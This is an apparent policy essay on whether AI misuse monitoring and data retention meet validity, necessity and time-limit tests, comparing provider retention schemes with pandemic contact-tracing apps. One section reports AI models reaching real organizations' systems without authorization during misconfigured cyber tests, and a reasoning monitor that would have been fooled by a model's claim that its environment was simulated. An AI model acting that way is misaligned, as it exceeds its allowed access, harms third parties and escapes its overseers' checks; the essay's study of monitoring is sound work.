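AI monitoring lacks much of what made these evaluations possible. Public health officials had a definition of a close contact and a test for the virus, so researchers could check the apps against these. Rao and colleagues found that people who monitor AI systems often have no equivalent. Participants in NIST's workshops described a lack of standards and said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

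Even with a clear target, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning examples whose correct classification is known. For deployed AI systems, these examples are often late, expensive or unavailable. A company can count the conversations its software flagged as fraud, but it may never learn which users were planning fraud. An error rate based on 50 examples can look identical on a dashboard to one based on 50,000, although the first could be far from the true rate. One participant called measuring uncertainty "extremely important" and complained that people ignore it in practice.

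Workshop participants also did not know what was supposed to happen after a monitor found an anomaly, and asked for thresholds that would trigger a correction or review. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. Participants also raised the streetlight effect (searching where data are easy to get) and Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target). For example, if a law rewarded companies for flagging few conversations, they could reduce the count by making their detectors less sensitive.

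These findings show which problems practitioners and researchers notice, not how often monitoring fails. Rao and colleagues also mention that other fields may already have useful methods under different names. The gaps still matter for a legislature, because if a statute requires companies to "monitor for serious risks" without naming a target or a response, nobody can later determine whether the monitoring worked.

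### Published error rates of misuse detectors

Developers publish performance figures for some AI monitors, including misuse detectors, which score what passes through a model and flag what looks dangerous. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a detector built by Reflection AI. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in a set of test sessions. A rival detector, which used a second language model to read the text, caught 72.7%.

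The figures come from test data. The harmless sessions were deliberately difficult, so the detector might raise fewer false alerts in ordinary use, but real attackers may behave differently from the simulated ones. A language model decided which segments counted as harmful, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model's labels.

Figures from live traffic have a different limitation, because the share of traffic a detector flags doesn't measure how many attacks it misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed to catch attempts to get help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In a shadow deployment, where the detector ran on live traffic without affecting users, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version.

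That 0.05% is an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges wrongly flagged, because some flags may have been correct. It can't be used to work out how many dangerous exchanges the detector missed, since nobody knows how many there were. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours to look for weaknesses, which is useful evidence about determined attackers but does not give a detection rate for real users.

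Results from one test may not carry over to another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that a low false-blocking rate on one set of harmless requests did not hold for legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. Its reference detectors blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 harmless requests. A chemistry teacher or a security engineer could therefore face many more false alerts than the average user. Because the test used selected requests, it did not estimate error rates in live traffic.

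None of these numbers covers referrals to the police, where a false alert can do far more damage than a refused answer.

### Why most alerts can be false

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts if the thing it looks for is rare. The share of alerts that are true is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where *p* is the proportion of conversations that are really dangerous, *s* is the detection rate, meaning the share of dangerous conversations that the detector flags, and *f* is the false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The top of the fraction counts true alerts, and the bottom counts all alerts.

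If a service has 10 million conversations and 100 of them are dangerous, a detector that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alerts will be true, because there are so many harmless conversations that even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false alerts than there are dangerous conversations.

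The result changes completely if danger is more common, as the table shows for the same detector.

| Dangerous conversations in 10 million | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | About 10,000 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

The same software could therefore be adequate for finding spam and very poor at finding people who plan a massacre. With only 100 dangerous conversations, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless conversation in 105,000 for half its alerts to be correct. Alfano and colleagues set a limit of 5% false positives on their test sessions. If that rate applied to every conversation in the example, it would produce about 500,000 false alerts.

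In a related field, a much higher proportion of alerts can be true. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a program that detects malicious software packages, including in PyPI, a public collection of Python code. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same as in the example of the 10 million conversations, the program produced an average of 2.48 true and 2.18 false alerts a day, so just over half were true. The proportion was higher because malicious packages made up a much larger share of what the program examined.

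Human review can also raise the share of alerts that are true. If reviewers in the example keep 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alerts remain, so about 46% are true. But the reviewers would discard nine or ten real cases, in addition to the five that the detector missed. They would also have to read about 10,000 private conversations, nearly all of them harmless, which would take around 840 hours at five minutes each.

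The 46% figure assumes that reviewers and the detector make independent errors. A reviewer who correctly dismisses 99% of ordinary conversations may do worse on the ones the detector wrongly flagged, such as a realistic scene from a crime novel. If reviewers kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain, and only 8% of the final alerts would be true.

There is some evidence against assuming that two checks make independent errors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that 15 of 21 pairs of automated monitors missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. That result concerns cases missed by software, not false alerts reviewed by humans, but it is a good reason to test a second check on the alerts it will actually receive.

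A monitor with a low share of true alerts can still be valid, depending on what an alert triggers. If an alert only makes a chatbot display a crisis line number, 99 unnecessary messages for each useful one may be acceptable, but the same ratio would be unacceptable if each alert suspended an account. An evaluation therefore has to report the share of true alerts among those that lead to each action, measured after any human review.

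The validity test also has to establish whether acting on a signal reduces harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and influence campaigns. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. This is evidence that it acts on at least some signals. But these cases don't show how many operations went unnoticed, or whether the people behind the disrupted ones moved to another company's model. Monitoring, like an app that few people install, has a limited effect if much of the dangerous activity takes place elsewhere.

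### Detecting harm and reconstructing it later

Monitoring can also help after harm is done, if the records let someone work out what happened. This purpose has its own standard of validity. A detector meant to stop an attack must work within seconds or minutes and may not need to store anything. An investigator can take months but needs complete records and a way to find the relevant ones. Evidence that logs helped an investigation therefore doesn't show that live scanning prevents harm.

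For example, after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic searched the stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models were supposed to be working in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

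That search covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August the company found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

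The stored transcripts revealed the incidents and also allowed the company to reassess them. In July, the company had thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Its researchers later restarted the models from points within the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and observed what they did. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had acted recklessly. They could not have run these experiments from a log that recorded only the time and type of each action.

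The company also used the records to test its monitors, and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A newer set of monitors, designed to check a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed one of the three incidents the company studied in depth. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor had treated that as true.

This is strong evidence for keeping records of tests, but it does not show that every retention requirement works. The first search missed one of the four incidents even though the record existed, so storing data is not enough. The wider search could also have missed incidents that its first pass did not flag. The only assessment so far is the company's own, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

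The transcripts came mainly from the company's testing and training, not from customers' conversations, so keeping them intruded on few people apart from anyone whose data the models had reached during the break-ins. Anyone who wants to justify keeping ordinary users' chats would need separate evidence that those chats help solve cases, such as evidence that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

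### Getting evidence before monitoring everyone

A demand for evidence is partly circular, because some evidence of how well monitoring works on a deployed system can come only from monitoring one. A strict test could therefore block the only way to meet it. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, needed live traffic to learn how often their detector would flag it.

A developer can find out whether monitoring works without blocking any users. It can gather evidence in stages, exposing more people only if the earlier results are good enough. It can begin with invented conversations and with real ones that volunteers agree to let researchers read. It can then run the detector silently on a sample of live traffic and have reviewers check the alerts. Only then would it act on alerts, at first for a limited group and a limited time.

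A small test can rule out a bad detector, but it cannot show that a detector is accurate enough to find rare events. If a detector raises no false alerts in *n* harmless conversations, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With no false alerts in 70 conversations, the rate could be about 4%, which would mean 400,000 false alerts in 10 million conversations. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test at least 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alert, and they must resemble the conversations the detector will be used on.

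Rare events also make it hard to measure detection. *One Detector Fits All* reports a 37-day trial of its software at a company. The software raised 46 false alerts, a little more than one a day, and staff needed only a few minutes a day to check them. But no attack occurred during the trial, so the researchers could not calculate a detection rate. They reported 97.12% accuracy, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 100%. Planting realistic test cases during a pilot, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, can reduce this problem, though real offenders may do something the testers did not imagine.

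Pilots also fail to show whether a tool works if too much else changes at the same time. Britain tried an early version of its contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight as part of a wider testing and tracing program. The epidemic there improved markedly, but according to Kendall and colleagues, researchers had no data to separate the app's effect from that of the other measures.

Introducing monitoring in stages could avoid this problem if the order were random. Wymant and colleagues had to approximate a randomised experiment by matching areas afterwards. If a law covered 40 companies, a regulator could draw lots to decide which 20 began monitoring in January and which began in July, then compare the harm on the two groups' services between those dates. With so few companies, the comparison would be rough and would work only for harms frequent enough to measure, such as fraud or account theft.

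No experiment of this kind can measure whether monitoring prevents a biological attack, because hopefully none will occur in either group. A legislature therefore has to rely on evidence about detection, timing and response, and on a reasoned estimate of what an intervention would prevent. Kendall and colleagues estimated averted infections in a similar way and published a range for the part they could not observe. A government that defends monitoring on these grounds should be equally open about which steps it has tested and which it has assumed.

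Whoever introduces the monitoring should decide in advance what result would end it. Otherwise its supporters can treat a year without attacks as proof that it works and a year with several as proof that the country needs more of it. *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* (2022), the medical journal version of the COVIDSafe evaluation, recommended building such evaluations into future systems to justify the investment. For a chatbot monitor, the criteria might be that it catches at least 80% of planted cases and that human review confirms at least one in five alerts. If it missed either target for six months, the provider would have to switch it off until a new pilot showed that the problem was fixed. The numbers depend on the harm and on what an alert triggers, but an independent reviewer can check whether the monitor met them only if they were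 written down before the results came in.

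## Necessity: is there a less intrusive way?

A monitoring measure can work well and still be unnecessary. Suppose a supermarket with a serious theft problem searches every customer's bag. The searches catch thieves, but if electronic tags at the exit would catch about as many, the shop does not need to search anyone. To show that a measure is necessary, its defenders have to compare it with the alternatives and show that nothing milder would work about as well. Defenders of surveillance often skip this comparison and conclude that a measure is necessary because its goal matters or because it helps.

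Such comparisons require some judgment. If the searches catch 50 thieves a month and the tags catch 47, most people would choose the tags, but they might choose the searches if the shop were a pharmacy and the thieves took opioids. It can also be hard to tell which measure is less intrusive, because one may collect less information while another shows it to fewer people.

### Manual tracing, phone tracing and on-device matching

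Interviews were the obvious alternative to a contact-tracing app, and whether they were good enough depended on the number of infections. COVIDSafe is hard to call necessary in New South Wales, where cases were few and interviewers could keep up. The case for an app was much stronger in England when infections were high and interviewers fell behind.

Interviews are not clearly less intrusive than an app, however. An interviewer learns the names of the people someone met, which officials never get from a decentralized app. But the person can choose not to mention a meeting, whereas the app records every participating phone nearby.

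Germany and Italy moved their contact-tracing apps from central to on-device matching. The on-device design was less intrusive and could still warn people who had been near an infected user, but it no longer helped the authorities enforce a quarantine. It was therefore an adequate alternative only if the purpose was to warn people. A government can rule out almost any less intrusive measure by defining its purpose broadly enough, so it should have to state the purpose before anyone compares designs.

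The two countries showed that a less intrusive design was available. They could not yet know how well it would work, because the best evidence came later, from the NHS app in England and Wales. Its availability also depended on decisions made by others, which in Italy's case were Apple and Google.

### The 30-day retention rule

In 2026, a dispute over business customers' data raised the same questions about AI. Many companies that use AI models had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. On June 9, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would retain all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them.

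The rule covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with more safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, although customers could keep them for older models. InfoQ (2026) reported that three days later, Anthropic had Amazon's cloud service revoke access to both models because of a US export control directive. The models returned on July 1.

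Anthropic justified the rule by saying that some misuse, such as espionage and data extortion campaigns, becomes visible only across many requests. Similarly, an insurer that shredded each claim after paying it would miss repeat claims for the same bicycle.

Anthropic employees could see a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it to be kept.

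The current wording is looser. Anthropic's help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when staff may read content, and the company may keep flagged material beyond 30 days. Another Anthropic help page, *Covered Models*, still allows this longer retention only for safety investigations and legal duties.

Securosis complained that businesses using the models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. It quoted a warning from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that the data would leave AWS's security boundary, although Anthropic's June notice had said that it would stay in the customer's AWS environment. With Fable 5.1, released on August 31, AWS no longer required this sharing. Instead, Amazon kept the data for up to 30 days, and its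 own staff reviewed it. This was already less intrusive than the June rule, because customers who had trusted Amazon with their data did not have to trust a second company.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic defended the rule. The company expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic probably believes this, since it accepted a commercial risk by imposing the rule. But the rule is essential only if no alternative would work, and a competitor announced an alternative about a week later.

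### Private Safety Processing

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. The companies disagreed about whether the provider's staff needed access to the content. For a customer with zero data retention, OpenAI's system works as follows:

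1. The customer sends a request, and the model responds.
2. The prompt and response go into encrypted storage that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated system examines them together with related interactions.
4. If the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and may share some of them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

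OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Its employees would have no copy of the keys. Both versions have an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI retains for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

The company planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. OpenAI's developer documentation now cites the white paper and lists the system as an option for approved customers that set up their own storage. The documentation also describes two ways OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer after written notice. Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which may contain flagged content and a sample of other requests, but no person may read them unless the law requires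 it. OpenAI can impose "Safety Retention" if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and staff may then read content that the company's detectors flag.

These terms make the privacy promise weaker than the August preview suggested. But they let OpenAI start with the least intrusive arrangement and become more intrusive only for particular customers, which fits the necessity principle better than applying the most intrusive arrangement to everyone.

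### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced its own alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Many of them understood why Anthropic wanted to retain data but found it hard to use a model on those terms, especially in regulated industries. A law firm, for instance, may handle privileged documents that outsiders are not allowed to see.

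Under the new system, a customer can keep its prompts and responses in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Wells Fargo said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a company has to choose each one it wants.

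*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system was in public beta by late November. Each alert is a "Safety Case", a file that contains no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the checks, and the data never leave its environment. Support for Microsoft's service is still to come. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the change as a softening of the June rule. The change goes no further than that, since 30-day retention remains the default for the covered models.

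The table compares the arrangements. The last column assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing, customer storage | Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer | OpenAI, in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
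| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
| What the automated check sees | Prompts and responses from up to 30 days | Prompts and responses from related interactions | Prompts and responses from related interactions | Prompts and responses in a rolling window |
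| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI learns the category and severity | The customer in full; OpenAI learns the category and severity | The customer |
| Who may read the content | A few approved reviewers, if a system has flagged it | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it or the law requires review | The customer |

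In all four arrangements, software reads the full text. A program cannot analyze text that it cannot decrypt, so a customer that holds the keys must still let the provider's system use them. With the keys, the customer can cut off access later, but until then it has to trust that the software does only what the provider promised.

The newer systems also keep more than the old form of zero data retention did. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia explained that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains some information over time. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

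Google Cloud takes this furthest in its terms for one of its own restricted models. It keeps logs of prompts and responses inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and does not encrypt them with the customer's keys. Google still describes the logs as meeting zero-retention standards for customers whose contracts rule out human review. So "zero data retention" can now mean that a complete conversation is stored for up to 30 days where the provider's staff are not allowed to read it.

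This matters for people who never signed a contract with the provider. Suppose a bank's AI agent reads an email from a customer who has fallen behind on her mortgage. Before June, the provider discarded its copy at once, but now a copy stays in the bank's cloud account for the length of the monitoring window. She is better off than if an AI company held a copy too, but worse off than before the change. The bank's employees may also be worse off if the stored prompts give their employer a new record of everything they asked.

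### Whether a milder design existed in June

A measure can be the mildest one available when it begins and lose that status later, so the milder system Anthropic was offering by November does not show that the June rule was never necessary. In June, Anthropic had no finished alternative to offer, and OpenAI's system was still in testing with early customers in August.

Some of the components existed before Anthropic's rule. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, whose first version appeared in June 2025, a year before the rule, describes the use of trusted execution environments and remote attestation. Trusted execution environments are sealed areas of a processor that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets a user's device check what software is running before it sends anything. But processing a message privately is a different task from searching weeks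 of a company's traffic for a slow attack. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali called the use of such technology for AI safeguards "an open area of exploration". Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

The lack of a finished system is a weaker excuse for Anthropic than it was for governments in 2020, because Anthropic chose its own release date and governments could not postpone the virus until engineers had built a better app. Anthropic could have built customer-controlled storage first, or held back the new models from customers with zero data retention until it was ready. Either choice would have left those customers without the best model for some months, and Anthropic might have lost some business. Whether those losses would have been too great is partly a question of proportionality, but Anthropic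 cannot show that it had no alternative by pointing only to a deadline it set itself.

Anthropic's conduct in September is stronger evidence against the rule, because the company waived for some customers the retention it had called essential in August. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and it later extended this to Fable 5.2. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the waiver ends on December 31, 2026, for eligible customers on Bedrock, after which automated systems will again analyze up to 30 days of traffic.

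The exemption might have been safe because it covers a company's own internal applications, Anthropic can withdraw it if it sees misuse, and detectors still check each request as it arrives. The arrangement is also temporary. But nearly all of this was possible in June. Anthropic could have exempted a well-known bank's internal use then, while retaining data from customers it knew less about. It may have learned over the summer which customers were low-risk, although it said the exemption was meant to make the transition smooth. On this evidence, the June rule was broader than necessary for at least some customers. It was easier to justify for companies that Anthropic could not vet or that offered the model to the public.

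### Whether the milder design detects as much

A less intrusive alternative counts against a measure only if it works about as well. The announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic give no detection rates for the new systems, so any comparison has to start from how the systems work.

Both still let software examine many requests together, which Anthropic said in June that it needed, but the provider can no longer read the result. Anthropic acknowledged that a person adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's staff do this. They know their business better than an outsider and can quickly tell when a strange series of requests came from an authorized security test. But they see only their own company's alerts, whereas a provider's reviewers can learn from cases at hundreds of companies and use them to improve the detector.

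OpenAI has a different problem because it can act against an account after seeing only an alert's category and severity. Suppose the system wrongly flags a hospital's research on a dangerous virus. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversations to discover the mistake. The hospital can appeal, but it may have to share confidential material to convince them, so its privacy depends on the detector making no serious mistake about it.

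Detection may also suffer if the data are spread across many separate stores. Under the June rule, Anthropic could in principle compare traffic from all the customers whose data it held. Anthropic says that effective detection requires comparing activity across time and accounts, and that the new system does this. If the system compares accounts only within each company, it could miss patterns that span several companies. It would miss far fewer of them if the automated checks can combine results from different customers.

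A less intrusive system can also detect more overall, because more people are willing to use it. A bank that refused to use Fable 5 under the June rule was outside Anthropic's new monitoring. It may have stayed with an older model or gone to another provider. Contact-tracing apps faced the same trade-off, because a design that collects more about each user achieves little if it drives most users away.

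A provider could compare retention and review by its own reviewers with a customer-controlled system by planting realistic test cases in the traffic of customers who agree to take part. Suppose it plants 200 cases, and its own reviewers find 180 while the customer-controlled system finds 176. The less intrusive system then works about as well, and the provider has little reason to insist on retention. If the less intrusive system finds only 110, the provider has an argument for retention, at least for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. It would have to publish results for each kind of misuse, since a system might be excellent at finding stolen credentials and poor at finding biological misuse.

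### Customers who review alerts about themselves

Alerting the customer works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses an employee's stolen credentials, the company wants to know immediately and has a strong reason to act. The same is usually true if an employee breaks the rules or an AI agent gets into a database it wasn't supposed to access.

The incentives are worse if the company's agent has harmed someone else. Suppose a logistics firm receives an alert that its agent has broken into a supplier's system. The firm could stop the agent without telling the supplier, and the supplier wouldn't know to ask about the alert. A reporting duty would help, but California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, not to customers like the logistics firm.

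If the customer is the wrongdoer, an alert sent only to the customer is useless and might even warn it that someone has noticed. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can act on it, including by imposing Safety Retention to investigate a suspicious customer more closely. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go directly to customers but no equivalent signal to Anthropic. Anthropic relies partly on choosing which customers are eligible, and under its temporary zero-retention arrangement it still enforces its usage policy and runs real-time detectors on all traffic.

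How well it works to let customers review their own alerts therefore depends largely on which customers are eligible. A large bank has regulators, a security department and a reputation to lose. A company founded last month may have none of these, and a provider could reasonably refuse to let it review its own alerts. Such a company could instead have an independent reviewer read flagged content on behalf of both the company and the provider, though it would then have to trust one more outsider.

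### Why consumer plans kept ordinary retention

None of these changes gave individual users more privacy. Anthropic said that the June rule did not affect its consumer plans because it already retained inputs and outputs on them. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business customers, and Axios reported that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans.

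Anthropic's explanation shows why nothing changed for consumers in June, but not that the existing retention was necessary. Necessity is harder to assume now that less intrusive systems exist for businesses. A person who asks a chatbot about a miscarriage has at least as strong an interest in privacy as a bank has in its spreadsheets.

There are practical reasons to treat the two groups differently. Most individuals have no cloud storage account to hold the data and no security team to review an alert. Anyone can open a consumer account, often without proving who they are, so the provider knows much less about the person than it does about a bank. And an alert that someone is planning a crime cannot go only to that person.

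These reasons rule out copying Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for consumers, but they do not rule out every less intrusive design. The provider could encrypt stored consumer chats, have automated systems examine them, and let staff read a conversation only if it is flagged. OpenAI's Private Retention comes close to this for businesses, without relying on the customer's own storage. Meta's system for WhatsApp shows that confidential processing can also work in a consumer service.

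Bargaining power probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important globally. These customers could refuse to buy, and their objections led to a new system within months. Individual users have no comparable way to object. The necessity principle comes from texts that protect individuals, so a provider that has built a less intrusive system for companies should have to explain why it can't offer something similar to everyone else.

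### Testing before release as an alternative

The least intrusive alternative would be to find the dangers before release and monitor no users. Developers can test a model with their own questions, so testing need not expose anyone's conversations. Under its safety framework for frontier models, Amazon tries to establish the most that a model can do in certain dangerous areas. If the model crosses a threshold, the company tests whether the safeguards are adequate and does not release the model until they are. It repeats the evaluation before any major update that could make the model meaningfully more capable.

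Testing can make some monitoring unnecessary. If thorough tests show that a model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon, there is little reason to search every user's chats for attempts to get such help. Anthropic's retention rule partly follows this logic, because it covers only models that the company considers a substantial step up in capability. Testing can also continue after release, as with the shop that asks its chatbot its own test questions about refunds every month.

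Testing cannot replace monitoring for the purpose Anthropic had in mind. According to Forrester, Anthropic said that its tests of Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat all the model's safeguards. The company still required data retention. These positions are consistent because testers can try only the attacks they think of, and Rao and colleagues found that controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

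Even a perfect test would only show what a model can do, while much misuse depends on who is using it and why. A model that helps a security engineer find a weakness in her own company's software can give the same help to someone who has stolen her password. The developer cannot remove that ability without making the model useless to the engineer, and no test before release can reveal that someone will steal her password. Monitoring is the more plausible choice here, but the provider still has to use the least intrusive form that works. That could mean alerting her employer to unusual activity on the account, without any of the provider's staff reading what she wrote.

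## Time limits: when must monitoring and its records end?

The time limit in the four-principle test exists to prevent a measure from continuing long after the reason for it has gone, even if the measure is the mildest one that works. Morley and colleagues rated an app more favourably if it had an explicit and reasonable end date, but a monitoring measure can have several end dates, and they may be years apart.

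Suppose a town puts cameras in its main square for a music festival. The council's permission lasts a year, the cameras run for four days, the police overwrite the footage after a month, and the council looks at the results every autumn. The town has set four separate clocks:

- how long the legal power to monitor lasts;
- how long the tool runs;
- how long the operator keeps each record;
- how often someone reviews the case for the measure.

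A strict limit on one of these does not make up for a missing limit on another. Running the cameras for only four days would be little comfort if the police kept the footage forever.

### How the pandemic measures ended

Britain set an end date for its emergency powers but not for its app. The Coronavirus Act 2020, which gave the authorities powers such as detaining people who might be infectious, became law on March 25, 2020. Most of its temporary provisions were due to expire after two years, though ministers could extend a provision by up to six months. The House of Commons also voted every six months on whether to continue the temporary provisions, and if it had voted against them, the government would have had to end them within 21 days. Most of them expired at the end of March 24, 2022.

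The NHS COVID-19 app did not depend on that act, and no other statute gave it an end date. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a dedicated law on contact-tracing data, but the government declined. The app ran until April 27, 2023, 13 months after most of the emergency powers had ended. After 14 days, each phone deleted the codes it had received from other phones. For England's human contact tracing, Public Health England, the agency then in charge, first planned to keep data about infected people for 20 years and later reduced this to eight.

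An Australian law of May 2020 set out how the COVIDSafe app would end. The health minister had to end the app's use once it was no longer needed or no longer likely to be effective, and had to report on it every six months. Phones kept contact data for 21 days, and the government had to delete the central database after the app closed. Together, these rules covered all four time limits. Vogt and colleagues reported that the app was of little use in New South Wales, but it stayed open until August 2022, when a new government closed it about three months after winning an election. An end date that depends on a minister's judgment is weak when ending the project means admitting that the minister's own government failed.

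A deletion rule for one database does not cover copies already taken from it. Singapore, for example, stopped using TraceTogether in February 2023 and deleted the identifiable data from its servers, except for data that the police had obtained in a murder case.

### Logging for life under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its monitoring duties on high-risk systems. These include standalone systems used for purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and systems that are part of a product, such as a medical device or a toy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows the text after its first substantial revision in July 2026.

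Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their whole lifetime. If a bank uses a credit-scoring system for 15 years, the system must still be able to log events in the last year. The logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (here the bank) monitor how the system operates.

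Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The bank therefore doesn't need 15 years of records, and could delete each one after six months if the purpose no longer required it. But these two articles don't set the maximum period that the four-principle test requires, so they wouldn't stop the bank from keeping all of its records.

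The test overlooks a good reason for the minimum retention period. Suppose the bank refuses someone a loan in January, and she learns in May that the system may have misread her income. If the bank had deleted the log in February, she could hardly prove the error. Morley and colleagues treated stored data mainly as a danger to the person it describes, but a person who wants to challenge a decision may need the record more than the company does. A sound rule for such logs would set both a minimum, to protect evidence, and a maximum, to protect privacy.

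How long a log can justifiably be kept depends on what it contains, and for most systems the act leaves the contents open. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked the result. Such a log can show that a particular person was at a railway station on a particular afternoon, but the minimum retention period is six months, the same as for a log of server errors.

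Providers must keep their technical documentation, quality-management papers and certificates for ten years after the system goes on the market, the longest fixed period in this part of the act. These records are less sensitive because they describe the system and its maker and need not identify any user, so keeping them that long intrudes on few people.

### Where an upper limit comes from

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supplies the missing maximum for personal data. Under Article 5, an organization may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require. The organization must be able to show that it complies, so the bank would have to explain in 2035 why it still needs a log from 2028. If the log contains no personal data, the GDPR sets no limit, and the four-principle test does not require one either.

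This maximum is not a fixed period. Each operator decides what its purpose requires, and a regulator or court may disagree years later. Regulators can make the rule more definite through guidance. In 2021, for instance, France's data protection authority recommended that organizations normally keep logs of activity on their computer systems for six months to a year. Without such guidance, a cautious company may keep logs too long because it finds a fine for a missing log easier to imagine than a complaint about an old one.

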